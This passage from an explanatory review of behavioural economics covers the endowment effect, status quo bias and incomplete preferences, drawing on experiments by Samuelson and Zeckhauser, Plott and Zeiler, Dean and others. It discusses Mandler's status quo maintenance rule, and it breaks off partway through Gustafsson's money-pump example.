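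If the same weight λ applies to losses of every kind, then people with a large endowment effect should also tend to turn down even bets, such as a coin toss to win or lose $10. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva review the evidence in *Caution and Reference Effects* (2024). Two studies had found a mild correlation in particular samples. Jonathan Chapman and colleagues, including Ortoleva, then studied four large representative samples and found no positive relationship in any of their tests. A sizeable share of people showed an endowment effect for a good but were neutral about an even bet to win or lose it.

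This is strong evidence against the simplest version of loss aversion. A defender could say that people weight losses differently in bets and in trades, but then the theory needs two weights instead of one. The gap is also three or four times as large for public goods as for mugs. Loss aversion can fit this pattern if people mind losing unfamiliar things more, but it does not predict it.

### Do people misunderstand the task?

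Many experiments measure willingness to accept by asking a seller to name a lowest price and then drawing a price at random. If the draw is at least as high as the seller's figure, the sale goes ahead at the drawn price. Asking for more than the thing is worth to you cannot get you a better price, and it can lose you a good sale. Someone who values a mug at $5 but asks for $7 will keep the mug when the draw is $6, and miss a $1 gain. People who are used to haggling may not realise this. If they don't, sellers will ask too much, buyers will offer too little, and the gap should shrink once they understand the procedure.

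Plott and Zeiler (2005) tested this idea in *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*. They trained their participants thoroughly and gave them paid practice with 14 lotteries before asking them to value a mug. The gap between selling and buying prices was no longer significant.

The lottery rounds started a long argument. The 2005 paper had not analysed them, and Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that a gap had persisted there. Their new experiments also found no gap for mugs and a lasting one for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that the lottery rounds were the practice, so nobody had practised before them. They also thought the lottery data were contaminated, because many participants had given irrational valuations and because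 sellers and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the same lottery would turn out. They conceded that two sentences of their abstract could mislead if read alone, but denied ever claiming that training removes all gaps. Their claim was about mugs, and the new mug data agreed with theirs.

Even the mug result is not settled. *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) reports a failed attempt to replicate it.

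If training does close the gap for mugs, that is as much a problem for an explanation based on incomplete preferences as it is for loss aversion. People don't learn what a mug is worth to them by learning how a random price works, so a person who could not rank the mug against $5 before the training should be no better able to do so afterwards. Training might still change what such a person writes down. The procedure treats everyone as having one true value for each item, so after 14 rounds a person without one may have learned to pick a figure somewhere in the middle and give it whether buying or selling.

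### A band of prices

Suppose a student thinks that any value from $2 to $8 is reasonable for a mug. She prefers $9 to the mug and the mug to $1, but within the $2 to $8 range, her valuation band, she ranks neither the mug nor the money above the other. If she follows status quo maintenance, she will sell a mug only for more than $8 and buy one only for less than $2, so her WTA is the top of the band and her WTP is the bottom. If she owns a mug and turns down $5, she will also turn down $5.50, just as the tenant did not prefer the slightly improved flat to the other one.

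The gap between the student's selling and buying prices depends on the rule as much as on the band. If she instead tossed a coin whenever the price fell between $2 and $8, she would be as likely to trade as to keep what she had, and the two prices would be the same on average.

Kahneman and colleagues came close to this idea. They wrote that goods and money are not strictly commensurate, and that the resulting "valuation ambiguity" is necessary, though not sufficient, for both loss aversion and the gap in prices. If people value a good within a band, the gap should be largest for goods whose dollar value they are least sure of. People know exactly what a token is worth, roughly what a mug is worth, and hardly at all what cleaner air is worth to them, and the ratios in Horowitz and McConnell's review rise in that order. The gap is also smaller among experienced traders of a good.

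Information about prices has a similar effect. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe 2012 experiments by Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick in which the gap shrank when people learned that the market price lay between the usual buying and selling prices, and grew when they heard a very high or very low price. A believable price between the buying and selling prices gives people a reason to move the two closer together.

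Weaver and Frederick argued instead that people dislike a bad deal, an explanation that requires no gap in anyone's preferences. Someone who values a mug at $2.50 and knows that it costs $6 in the shop won't pay more than $2.50, but won't sell it for much less than $6 because that would be letting it go too cheaply. These two prices are close to the Cornell medians. The explanation works less well for goods such as clean air, which have no shop price but have some of the largest ratios.

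Studies of people's uncertainty support the band more directly. McGranaghan and Otto (2022), in *Choice uncertainty and the endowment effect*, reported experimental evidence that uncertainty about the choice itself contributes to the effect. In an earlier experiment, Dubourg, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1994) examined the range of values that people had in mind. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the imprecision of people's preferences had some relation to the endowment effect. People tended to choose a WTA above the middle of their range and a WTP below it. This is the direction the band would predict, but the effect is weaker than if people chose the very top and the very bottom. Many people apparently had a single figure in mind, somewhere inside the range, that moved with their role.

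The choosers in the 1990 experiments are harder to explain with incomplete preferences. They had to pick the mug or the cash at every price and had no status quo to keep, so a band of prices where preferences are incomplete doesn't determine what they would choose within it. Their medians were close to the buyers', although one might expect them to fall around the middle of the band.

### Caution without a gap

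Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer a model that explains the choosers as well. Their model starts from the same uncertainty about what a mug is worth, but the person in it always reaches a decision. She has a set W of utility functions that she considers plausible. For an option p, which may be a lottery, and a function v in the set, c(p, v) is the sum of money that would be exactly as good as p according to v. She then gives the option its most pessimistic value:

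V(p) = inf c(p, v), taken over every v in W,

where inf means the lowest value, or the limit if there is no lowest. Each option is a change from a reference point, which here is what she already has.

Suppose the student has two functions, one that values a mug at $2 and one that values it at $8. Her prices follow in three steps:

1. If she buys a mug for z dollars, the change is worth 2 − z on the first function and 8 − z on the second. The lower figure is 2 − z, so she will pay at most $2.
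2. If she sells a mug for r dollars, the change is worth r − 2 or r − 8. The lower figure is r − 8, so she will accept no less than $8.
3. If she owns nothing and chooses between a mug and cash, the mug is worth $2 or $8. The lower figure is $2, so she takes the cash whenever it is more than $2.

When she buys, she guards against the mug being worth little, and when she sells, against its being worth a lot. Neither function gives losses extra weight. An even bet to win or lose $10 has zero value under both, so she is neutral about it, yet her WTA is still four times her WTP. The model therefore allows for the people Chapman and colleagues found who show an endowment effect without loss aversion in bets. More generally, if the set of functions treats gains and losses symmetrically, WTA is never below WTP, and it is strictly higher whenever two of the functions give different prices. A person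 who used the most optimistic value instead would show the opposite of the endowment effect.

The student with a band and the cautious student set the same selling and buying prices, but they have different preferences. When offered $5 for her mug, the student with a band ranks neither the mug nor the money higher and keeps the mug because of her rule, while the cautious student keeps it because she prefers it to the money. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drew on work on incomplete preferences and describe caution as a way of completing them, but they stress that the preferences in their model are complete. So even if uncertainty about trade-offs causes the endowment effect, people may still be able to rank every pair of options when they come to choose.

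### A gap without ownership

*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, attributes the endowment effect to conservatism in how people act on incomplete preferences, rather than to loss aversion in how they value things. A study in its supplement can help separate these explanations.

The method comes from research on vague words. In 1999 Nicolao Bonini and colleagues asked some Italian participants for the smallest height that makes a man tall, and others for the greatest height at which a man is not tall. The average answers were 181.5 cm and 160.5 cm. People were apparently unwilling to call men between those heights either tall or not tall.

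The mug study applied this to prices. The researchers showed 470 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, a picture of a university mug and asked each of them one question on paper. One group imagined owning the mug and gave the price above which they would sell it. A second group gave the price below which they would buy it. The other two groups imagined choosing between the mug and some money. One gave the sum above which they would take the money, and the other gave the sum below which they would take the mug. The researchers analysed the 464 answers that were precise and below $50.

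The table compares the average answers with the predictions for three imaginary students. Each student has the same selling price as the others and the same buying price as the others, and they differ only when they own nothing. The first values a mug at $4 and counts losses double. The second is the cautious student with values of $2 and $8. The third has a band from $2 to $8 within which she won't commit to either option.

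| Question | Loss aversion | Caution | Valuation band | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the mug above | $8 | $8 | $8 | $11.23 |
| Buy the mug below | $2 | $2 | $2 | $7.02 |
| Take the money above | $4 | $2 | $8 | $9.50 |
| Take the mug below | $4 | $2 | $2 | $7.36 |

The usual endowment effect appeared, with a gap of $4.21 between selling and buying prices. But there was also a statistically significant gap of $2.14 (p = .01) between the last two groups, who owned nothing and so had nothing to lose. Someone with a complete ranking should switch from the mug to the money at a single price, however the experimenter asks. A band predicts two switching prices, because between them the person will not say that they would take the money or that they would take the mug. Loss aversion or caution would need an extra assumption to explain the second gap, perhaps that asking about taking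 the money makes people imagine they already own the mug.

The gap without ownership was about half the size of the gap with it. The supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* reports that this difference was not statistically significant (p = .079), but that isn't evidence that ownership makes no difference. A 95 per cent interval for the extra gap in the trading groups, calculated from the means and standard deviations, runs from about −$0.20 to $4.40, so ownership may have added nothing or more than the entire gap that appeared without it. Loss aversion could easily be contributing to the gap alongside a band.

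The choices were also hypothetical. Horowitz and McConnell found that real and imaginary payments give similar ratios, which is some reassurance about the sellers and buyers but does not cover the other two groups. Those groups differed in what they said they would do, and a student reluctant to write "I would take the money" at $8.50 might readily take the cash if it were offered. The wording could also have contributed to the gap. Students looking for the smallest acceptable sum may have started high and stopped too soon on the way down, while those looking for the largest sum may have started low. The averages would then differ even if every student had a complete ranking and was only a little vague about where it switched.

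Each student answered only one question, so the range from $7.36 to $9.50 is a gap between group averages, not any one person's band. The same $2.14 gap would appear if every student had a band that wide, or if a quarter of them had bands four times as wide and the rest had none. The students also differed from one another far more than the groups did, with standard deviations of $5.55 and $6.94 in the two groups without ownership. To measure one person's band, an experimenter would have to ask that person both questions, preferably with a real mug and real money.

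## Why do people stay with the current or default option?

A student who ranks neither a mug nor $5 above the other may keep whichever she has. The same habit could explain why people so often keep their jobs, insurers and pension funds. But they might also stay because switching is a nuisance, or because they have never looked at the alternatives.

### The same options with and without a current one

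In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students a questionnaire about imagined decisions. In one question, the student inherits money and can invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, Treasury securities or municipal bonds. In other versions, much of the inheritance is already invested in one of the four, and the question states that the taxes and fees for changing it are insignificant. Each student answered only one version of a question, so the researchers compared groups.

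| Investment | Share choosing it when it was current | When nothing was current | When another option was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| High-risk company | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Treasury securities | 29% | 18% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 47% | 32% | 21% |

Some of these groups had fewer than 20 students. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked six such questions, with two, three or four options, and in 46 of 66 cases an option was most popular when it was current and least popular when another option was. If S is an option's share of the choices when nothing is current, the equations that best fitted the data were:

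- share when the option is current = 0.17 + 0.83S
- share when another option is current = 0.83S

These are the shares we would see if 17 per cent of the students kept their current option and the other 83 per cent chose as if they had no current option. The 17 per cent might have been unable to rank the options, but we can't infer from the equations why they stayed.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions in two online experiments with 311 and 316 Americans, using only the versions with four options. They found good support for the bias in questions about a road-safety budget, an investment and a job, but little or none in a question about the colour of a new car. They suggest several reasons for the exception: the buyer could change the colour just by telling the dealer, the buyer did not own the car yet, and most people have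 firmer tastes in colours than in investments or safety budgets. If gaps in preferences cause the bias, it should be weak where people's tastes are firm, but the ease of switching or the lack of ownership would explain the exception just as well.

### Health plans, pensions and car insurance

Outside the laboratory, status quo bias is harder to identify, because people may keep an option that they would choose again. Samuelson and Zeckhauser therefore compared Harvard employees who first chose a health plan in 1985 or 1986 with colleagues of similar age who had enrolled before 1980, when fewer plans were available. Among those aged 21 to 31, 27.4 per cent of the earlier group had the long-established Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 6.4 per cent of the newcomers. Among those aged 52 to 61, the figures were 50.0 and 24.7 per cent. Only about 3 per cent of employees switched plans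 in a typical year. The researchers calculated that the earlier group's choices would have come close to the newcomers' only if switching had been about ten times as common.

Employees had a reason to stay in their health plan, since moving to one of the newer plans could mean giving up a doctor. When Blue Cross/Blue Shield introduced a version of its plan with lower premiums and higher deductibles, 466 employees moved to it from the standard plan within a year, about 5 per cent of everyone enrolled. Few moved to the other new plans, so paperwork alone did not keep people where they were. Perhaps they could easily weigh a premium against a deductible but found it hard to compare two different systems of care. Or they may just have wanted to keep their doctors, or to avoid studying several unfamiliar plans.

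The pension data show less status quo bias than the low rate of switching suggests. University staff across the United States could divide their contributions between a bond fund and a share fund, and could change the split every year at no cost. Almost all those surveyed knew this, yet only 28 per cent had ever made a change, and only a third thought their original split had been an informed choice. However, new and long-standing members of the same age had fairly similar splits. Among those in their thirties, for example, 49 per cent of new members and 48 per cent of long-standing ones put half in each fund. Most long-standing members could therefore have had the split they would have chosen if they were choosing again.

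Xiao and colleagues describe a 1993 study of car insurance by Eric Johnson and others, in which the default policy differed between two states. In Pennsylvania, where drivers started with a full right to sue, 75 per cent kept it although they could have given it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, where drivers started with a limited right, only 20 per cent said they would pay more for the full one. If drivers in the two states had similar tastes and faced similar prices, 55 per cent of them would have stayed with whichever policy was the default. This is a very large effect, but the figures do not show how many of the 55 per cent had compared the two policies and found neither better.

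### How to tell the other explanations from a gap

Each of the other explanations predicts something different from a gap combined with Bewley's rule of status quo maintenance.

| Possible cause of staying | What an experimenter could change | If this is the only cause | If the cause is a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is costly | Make switching free and effortless | The bias disappears | People still stay |
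| People don't pay attention | Make everyone study the options before choosing | The bias disappears | People still stay |
| People read the default as advice | Let people see a coin toss pick the default | The bias disappears | People still stay |
| People prefer omission to action | Make people act to keep what they have, and switch them if they do nothing | People let the switch happen | People act to keep what they have |
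| People are averse to losses | Add more alternatives to the same current option | Nobody who would have left now stays | Some people may stay, if they can't rank the alternatives |

Switching costs and inattention explain little of the status quo bias in the questionnaires. Samuelson and Zeckhauser ruled out switching costs in several questions. Xiao and colleagues had participants answer questions about the scenario, including what the current option was, before showing them the choices. Some participants may still have imagined switching costs that the questions did not mention, such as having to move house for a new job.

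People may also keep the current option because they take it as advice, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought a student might keep the current safety budget because they assumed somebody had chosen it for good reason. Xiao and colleagues also found the strongest bias in this question. Similarly, people might take an inherited portfolio as the great uncle's recommendation.

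Doing nothing doesn't always preserve the status quo. If a magazine subscription lapses unless the reader renews it, the status quo is having the magazine, but the default, which is what happens if the reader does nothing, is losing it. *Status Quo Bias in Large and Small Choice Sets* (Dean, 2008) cites two experiments that separated the preference for inaction from the preference for the status quo. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found only a preference for inaction in 1992, while Maurice Schweitzer found in 1994 that both preferences had similar effects. Ritov and Baron's result is a problem for status quo maintenance, but not necessarily for gaps in preferences, because a reader who can't rank the magazine against the money might do nothing rather than act to keep the status quo.

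The default may also affect which option people think about first. According to a reviewer for Peer Community In, a platform that publishes peer reviews, a 2011 experiment by Isaac Dinner and colleagues found that the default no longer had a statistically significant effect when people had to think first about the good qualities of the alternative. This result fits either a person who has a ranking but recalls only part of what matters to it, or one who has a gap in their preferences and fills it with the first good reason that comes to mind.

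Samuelson and Zeckhauser argued that loss aversion could not fully explain the bias, because they had found it in questions that did not mention gains or losses. These questions covered the budget, the car colour and a series of decisions about leasing aircraft. Their argument now looks weak. The car colour result did not replicate well, and the leasing results were mixed. Xiao and colleagues' version of the budget question describes the alternatives as cutting one safety programme's budget and raising the other's, which readers could easily see as a loss and a gain.

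### Longer menus

Loss aversion belongs to a wider family of models in which the status quo affects how much people value each option, but people still choose according to a complete ranking. The ranking stays the same as long as the status quo does. So in these models, someone who would give up the status quo for an option on a short menu would not keep the status quo if more options were added.

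Decision avoidance means falling back on the status quo to escape a hard choice. It predicts that some people who would leave the status quo for a single alternative will keep it when a second is added. Suppose a tenant lives in flat C, which scores (2, 2) for location and space. If flat A, at (5, 2), is the only alternative, she moves, because she gains a better location and loses no space. If flat B, at (2, 5), is also available, she ranks both A and B above C but neither above the other. If she moves only when one flat is clearly best, she now stays in C. Under plain status quo maintenance, she could move to either flat, and adding options would only give her more chances to find something better than C.

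In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results, an option's share was about 17 percentage points higher when it was the current option than when another option was, whether the menu had two, three or four options. These results are sometimes taken as evidence that longer menus strengthen the bias, but this is true only in relative terms, because 17 points is a bigger proportional gain for an option that would otherwise get 25 per cent of the choices than for one that would get 50. Dean points out that a model in which the status quo shifts preferences can also produce this pattern.

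Dean tested for an absolute increase, using lotteries with real payoffs. To create a status quo, he first had people choose between one good lottery and two much worse ones. The lottery they picked, almost always the good one, became the status quo, and they could then keep it or swap it for another on a new menu. Because people had picked the status quo themselves, they had little reason to take it as advice.

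In one experiment, the status quo was lottery R, an 80 per cent chance of $4 and a 20 per cent chance of $20. Each of 35 people chose from menus of three, 12 and 20 lotteries, none of which was plainly better than another. Thirteen people (37 per cent) chose another lottery from a smaller menu but R from a larger one, and were otherwise consistent. Dean calculated that 14 per cent would have done so if people had a complete ranking but chose with some random noise. When R was on the menus but was not the status quo, only two of 16 people switched to it in this way.

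Gaps in people's preferences could explain this result, since longer menus contained more lotteries that were hard to compare. Dean's next experiment tested that explanation. People chose between R and lottery M, which paid $4 or $9 with equal chances. The menu contained either only these two options or also ten lotteries that were plainly worse than R or M.

| Menu | Chose R when R was current | Chose R when M was current |
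|---|---|---|
| R and M | 47% (8 of 17) | 37% (7 of 19) |
| R, M and ten worse lotteries | 100% (19 of 19) | 50% (10 of 20) |

The status quo had little effect when people chose between R and M alone, but a large effect when the menu also included ten lotteries that hardly anyone wanted. A shift in preferences cannot explain this. Neither can a fixed gap in preferences, because adding plainly worse options doesn't make R and M harder to compare. The effort of reading a longer list could explain it.

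Dean's own explanation is information overload, in which people can compare fewer pairs of options as the menu gets longer. One could call this a kind of incompleteness, but a shorter list would remove it. It also doesn't explain why the longer menu strengthened the status quo effect for R but not for M. In a similar experiment with R and a riskier lottery, the status quo had no effect with two options on the menu but a significant effect with six. This may explain why Samuelson and Zeckhauser, whose menus had at most four options, found no absolute increase.

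### A default that changes people's appetite for risk

On short menus, a default can do more than make people stay with it. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021), in *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, had 211 people, mostly students, each choose one lottery and play it for real money. Lottery A gave a 25 per cent chance of £2, a 25 per cent chance of £4 and a 50 per cent chance of £6. Lottery B had the same average payout but was riskier, with a higher top prize. One group chose between A and B. A second group could also choose a decoy, a lottery plainly worse than A. A third group saw the same three lotteries, but each person had already received a printed card for B, and an experimenter would come to their desk to change it if they chose another lottery.

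| Group | Chose A | Chose B | Chose the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, no default (74 people) | 66% | 34% | – |
| A, B and decoy, no default (78 people) | 54% | 45% | 1% |
| A, B and decoy, already holding B (59 people) | 37% | 61% | 2% |

Anyone who dislikes risk and maximises expected utility should choose A in every group. Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou conclude that holding B turned some people from risk-averse to risk-seeking. When asked for their reasons, 31 per cent of the first group mentioned the largest possible prize or a taste for risk, compared with 68 per cent of those who had been holding B. Only one person in the third group mentioned convenience.

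The change is smaller between the two groups that saw the same menu. Holding B raised its share from 45 to 61 per cent, and the fall in A's share was just short of significance at the usual level (p = .059). The first and third groups differ by much more, but the third group also had a decoy on its menu. Most of the shift in stated reasons had also appeared in the second group, which had no default, as 53 per cent of that group gave a reason of the same kind.

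Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou explain the reversal with a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people compare each prize they might win with every prize their current lottery might have paid. Ordinary loss aversion is not enough to produce the reversal in this model. If people value each extra pound less than the last and give losses at least as much weight as gains, someone holding B still values A at least as much as B. The reversal requires dropping one of those two assumptions, for instance by assuming that people give gains more weight than losses.

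Gaps in preferences can explain the same choices without any change in attitudes to risk. A student might be unable to rank A's better chance of winning its top prize against B's larger top prize. With no default, she goes by the chances and takes A, but if she already holds B, she keeps it. If some students kept whatever they held and the rest chose like the second group, the keepers would have to be about 29 per cent of all students. Because each person chose only once between the two main lotteries, the experiment cannot distinguish these students from people whose preferences had shifted.

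Another of Dean's experiments is more informative because it included a third lottery that was riskier than the status quo. This lottery, E, gave an 80 per cent chance of $3 and a 20 per cent chance of $23, and its average payout was slightly lower than R's. When people chose among M, R and E with no status quo, 15 per cent took E. When R was the status quo, 44 per cent took E, and R's share fell from 52 to 32 per cent. A shift in preferences could explain this move towards a riskier option. Gaps in preferences could explain it only if many people firmly ranked E above R but could not rank either against M, which seems unlikely. When the menu had 20 lotteries, making R the status quo did not draw more people to E.

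### How much is left for incomplete preferences?

Gaps in preferences explain the least on long menus, where even useless options strengthen the bias, and in real decisions about insurance and pensions, where costs and habit could account for most of it. They are a more plausible explanation when the menu is short and people have read about the options, can switch freely and face an unfamiliar trade-off. This makes them a more plausible explanation for choices about the safety budget than for choices about the colour of a car. Even in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires, however, gaps combined with status quo maintenance could account for at most about 17 per cent of the choices, and some of those students were probably averse to losses or took the current option as advice. In Dean's choice between R and M, the figure was only ten percentage points, although with such small groups the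 true figure could be zero or as high as 40. Gaps could be more common than these figures suggest, because people who can't rank two options don't always keep the one they have.

Answers to one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions suggest a gap in preferences, even though few people kept the status quo. Students had to decide how much water a town should get in a drought, after reading how much the previous commissioner had allocated. When the old figure was 100,000 acre-feet, the most common answer was 150,000. When it was 200,000 or 300,000, the most common answer was 200,000, and only 6 per cent of those who started from 300,000 kept it. Someone who thinks anything from 150,000 to 200,000 is reasonable might answer this way, moving from the old figure to the nearest reasonable one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser attribute the pattern to anchoring, in which people start from the old figure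 and adjust it too little. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask the students who chose 150,000 whether 200,000 would be worse. Students who had anchored on the old figure should say yes, while those with a gap should be unable to say.

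## Can it be rational to keep what you have when you cannot rank the alternatives?

People who can't rank two options sometimes keep the one they already have. Economists usually call this a bias, but Mandler argues in two papers, from 2004 and 2005, and in his 2025 book, *Economics without Preferences*, that it protects people's interests.

### One person or several?

Behavioural economists usually explain people's tendency to keep what they have by assuming that their preferences change with what they own. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the same person with two different holdings as two separate people, so we cannot judge whether a choice leaves the person better or worse off.

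Loss aversion can make a student turn down $5 for a mug she owns, yet take $5 rather than the mug when she owns neither. Her preferences therefore conflict about whether she is better off with the mug or with $5. An economist could declare one of these preferences to be her real one, but her choices don't reveal which it is.

In Mandler's alternative, her preferences are incomplete but do not depend on what she owns. If $5 falls inside her valuation band, she ranks neither the mug nor the money higher. Status quo maintenance then explains why she keeps the mug when she has it and would keep the $5 if she had that instead.

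Mandler also thinks his theory is easier to test. In *The Rationality of Choice*, a chapter of the 2025 book, he says that behavioural economics "courts unfalsifiability" by giving a person a separate preference at every decision. If preferences can change with ownership in any way, someone might swap a mug for a pen today and swap back tomorrow. Fixed preferences combined with status quo maintenance rule this out, because the first swap shows that the person ranks the pen higher.

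The charge is fair against a theory that puts no limits on how preferences change, but less fair against loss aversion as Kahneman and colleagues used it, where one value for the mug and one weight on losses determine every price. This version of loss aversion also rules out swapping in both directions, as long as losses count at least as much as gains, but it still doesn't settle whether the student is better off with the mug.

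### How free swapping can leave a person worse off

The tenant's case shows why the rule protects people. Her weights on location range from 0.3 to 0.7, so she ranks flat A+ (6, 2) above flat A (5, 2) but can't rank either against flat B (2, 5).

Suppose she lives in A+ and will accept any swap unless the new flat is worse.

1. Someone offers her B for A+. She ranks neither higher, so she accepts.
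2. Someone offers her A for B. Again she ranks neither higher, so she accepts.

She now lives in A, which is worse than A+ at every weight she considers reasonable. If she had followed status quo maintenance, she would have refused the first swap and kept A+. The rule lets her move only to a flat she ranks above her current one, so by transitivity she can never end up with a flat worse than the one she started with.

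In *Marginal Utility Matters*, Mandler makes the stronger claim that the person will not end up with an option worse than one they could have reached by trading differently. For simple swaps the proof is short. Suppose the tenant ends up in flat F after being offered a better flat, G. She only ever moves to a better flat, so the flat she had when offered G was either F or worse than F. G was therefore better than that flat, and she would have taken it. Any later move would have been to a still better flat, so she couldn't have ended up in F. The proof assumes that she would get the same offers whatever flat she held.

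When she considers a swap, she only has to check the weight that makes it look worst. If she lives in A, she judges B with a weight of 0.7 on location, so she wants at least 2.33 points of space to give up a point of location. If she lives in B, she judges A with a weight of 0.3, so she will give up at most 0.43 points of space to gain a point of location. Mandler describes this procedure as a way of optimising and not an impulsive reaction to losses, though an observer might well see it as loss aversion.

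### A cycle that does no harm

An economist who reads preferences off the tenant's choices will think that she contradicts herself.

| Current flat | Flat on offer | Her choice | What the observer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | keeps A | A above B |
| B | A+ | keeps B | B above A+ |
| A+ | A | keeps A+ | A+ above A |

The preferences the observer records form a cycle. Someone who really had these preferences would be open to a money pump, paying to move from B to A, from A to A+, from A+ to B, and so on. The tenant would accept only the move from A to A+, which is an improvement. The cycle appears only because the observer ignores which flat she had at the time of each choice.

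Mandler concludes that people can break the standard axioms of rationality without harm, whichever way economists define preference. Their preferences can have gaps if preferences are judgements about what is better, or be intransitive if preferences are whatever people choose. He infers that status quo bias need not fade when people have time to reflect, because nothing is wrong with it. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield uses a similar idea to respond to Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who claim that "better than" is not transitive. He suggests instead that rational people may find some options incommensurate and reasonably keep the status quo.

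The argument shows that status quo maintenance is a safe rule, but not that people with gaps in their preferences have to follow it. In a one-off choice there are no later swaps to guard against, and Mandler requires only that people not choose an option when they rank another available one above it. Jack Knetsch offered students a single swap between a mug and a chocolate bar. If they couldn't rank the two, neither keeping nor swapping would have harmed them. If they were following Mandler's rule, it was presumably out of a habit that helps them in other situations.

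Other rules also prevent the loss. The tenant could use a weight of 0.5 for every choice. Or she could compare the flats by their lowest scores, which are 3.2 for A+ and 2.9 for both A and B, and so refuse to leave A+. Mandler discusses this kind of caution as another way of choosing without a preference. Status quo maintenance is special because it needs no extra weight or score and no memory of earlier choices.

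### A complete ranking behind the same behaviour

In *Rational choice with status quo bias*, Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) proposed a model that can produce the same tendency to keep the current option. A person with no status quo chooses by a complete ranking, while a person with one leaves it only for an option that is better on every one of several criteria. If several options meet that test, the person chooses among them by the complete ranking.

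Suppose the tenant's criteria are her scores at weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and her complete ranking uses a weight of 0.6. She keeps A if she has A and keeps B if she has B, as in Mandler's theory. But if she has neither flat, she always picks A, which scores higher at a weight of 0.6. If she lives in flat C, which is worse than both, she always moves to A, whereas Mandler's tenant might move to either A or B.

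An experimenter could therefore compare the two models by asking people to choose repeatedly when they have no current option to keep. Consistent choices would fit Masatlioglu and Ok's model, while inconsistent choices would suggest gaps in people's preferences, although noise could also cause the inconsistency.

The models can also differ on whether staying is a mistake. If a weight of 0.6 reflects what the tenant thinks is better for her, she misses an improvement by staying in B, but if she uses that weight only when she is forced to choose, she loses nothing that she can identify. Gerasimou (2015) is closer to Mandler on this point, because his model of status quo bias uses a single ranking that may have gaps and does not depend on what the person has.

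### Where the rule misses a gain

Status quo maintenance can stop people from taking a step that would lead to something better. Suppose the tenant lives in A, and the owner of A+ will swap only for B. The tenant could get A+ by first swapping A for B, but under the rule she refuses that swap and stays in A. She is no worse off than when she began, but she has missed a flat she ranks above her own. Mandler's stronger claim fails here because what the tenant can get depends on what she holds.

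The rule can also miss gains when people own several things, even if the offers do not depend on what they hold. This limit goes back to Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). Suppose, for example, that an investor owns both A and B and judges flats as the tenant does. Flat B+ scores (2, 6), so it is better than B but unranked against A.

1. Someone offers B+ for A. The investor ranks neither higher, so she refuses.
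2. Someone offers A+ for B. She ranks neither higher, so she refuses again.

She still owns A and B. If she had accepted both offers, she would own A+ and B+, which are better than A and B respectively. She applied the rule correctly to each swap, but the two swaps together would have been a clear improvement.

She could avoid this by treating her choices as precedents. After refusing to give up A for B+, she would treat A as at least as good as B+. Since A+ is better than A, and B+ is better than B, she would also have to treat A+ as better than B. She would then accept the second offer and end up with A and A+. She can't rank this pair against A+ and B+, so she would not have missed an improvement that she could identify.

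Simulations in the supplement to *Choices Without Preferences* give some idea of how often this would matter. Each simulated trader held two goods, and each good had two qualities, scored at random between 0 and 1. Traders ranked one good above another only if it was at least as good in both qualities and better in one. In each of 50 periods, they were offered a new random good in exchange for one of their own. Each comparison used a million runs, in which two traders received the same offers but followed different rules for swaps that their preferences did not settle. A trader did better if their goods could be matched one-to-one with the other trader's so that none was worse than its match and at least one was better.

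| Rules compared | How often the first did better | How often the second did better |
|---|---|---|
| Following precedents against choosing at random | often | never |
| Status quo maintenance against choosing at random | often | 0.24% |
| Following precedents against status quo maintenance | 0.34% | never |

These figures are for traders with perfect memories. Both careful rules often beat random choice, and status quo maintenance very rarely missed an opportunity. When traders had a 1 per cent chance of permanently forgetting each precedent in each period, those following precedents sometimes ended up with a worse pair than those who kept the status quo. At 10 per cent, status quo maintenance had a much larger advantage, and following precedents had less of an advantage over choosing at random.

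The traders following precedents chose at random whenever they had no precedent. A variant that kept the status quo in those cases coped better with forgetting. The researchers also suggest storing precedents more simply, as a range of acceptable weights. The tenant's range starts at 0.3 to 0.7 and narrows to 0.5 to 0.7 if she picks A over B. She must then pick A+ over B, because A+ is better than B at any weight above 3/7. She has to remember only two numbers, but each choice may commit her to ranking some options she could not rank before.

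The results depend on the offers being random. If two goods each have two random qualities, there is an even chance that neither is better in both, so there were many pairs the traders could not rank. But nobody was choosing offers to exploit those gaps. An actual market might produce linked opportunities more often, particularly if one trade gives access to another. The percentages also measure how often a trader did better, not by how much.

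### Can someone exploit a person with gaps?

The loss from A+ through B to A is a kind of money pump, because a dealer could charge for each swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses more elaborate pumps to argue that rational people must have complete preferences. In his view, a person needs only to be disposed to rank any two options when they compare them, and need not have ranked every pair in advance. Similarly, a calculator needs only a method for adding any two numbers it receives.

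Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump is a poor way to exploit anyone. The tenant might accept B and then stop, and the dealer would only have exchanged one flat for another. A careful tenant can also foresee the risk. If she gives up A+ for B, she may end up with B, which she doesn't prefer to A+, or with A, which she ranks below A+. Gustafsson therefore thinks she should refuse the first swap.

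He then designs a pump that turns this caution against her. Suppose the tenant lives in A, and fees of $10 or $20 are too small to settle a comparison between A and B. A dealer will make her up to four offers. If she accepts one, the dealing ends. If she refuses, she gets the next one, and if she refuses them all, she keeps A for free. The offers are:

1. A with a $10 fee
2. A with a $20 fee
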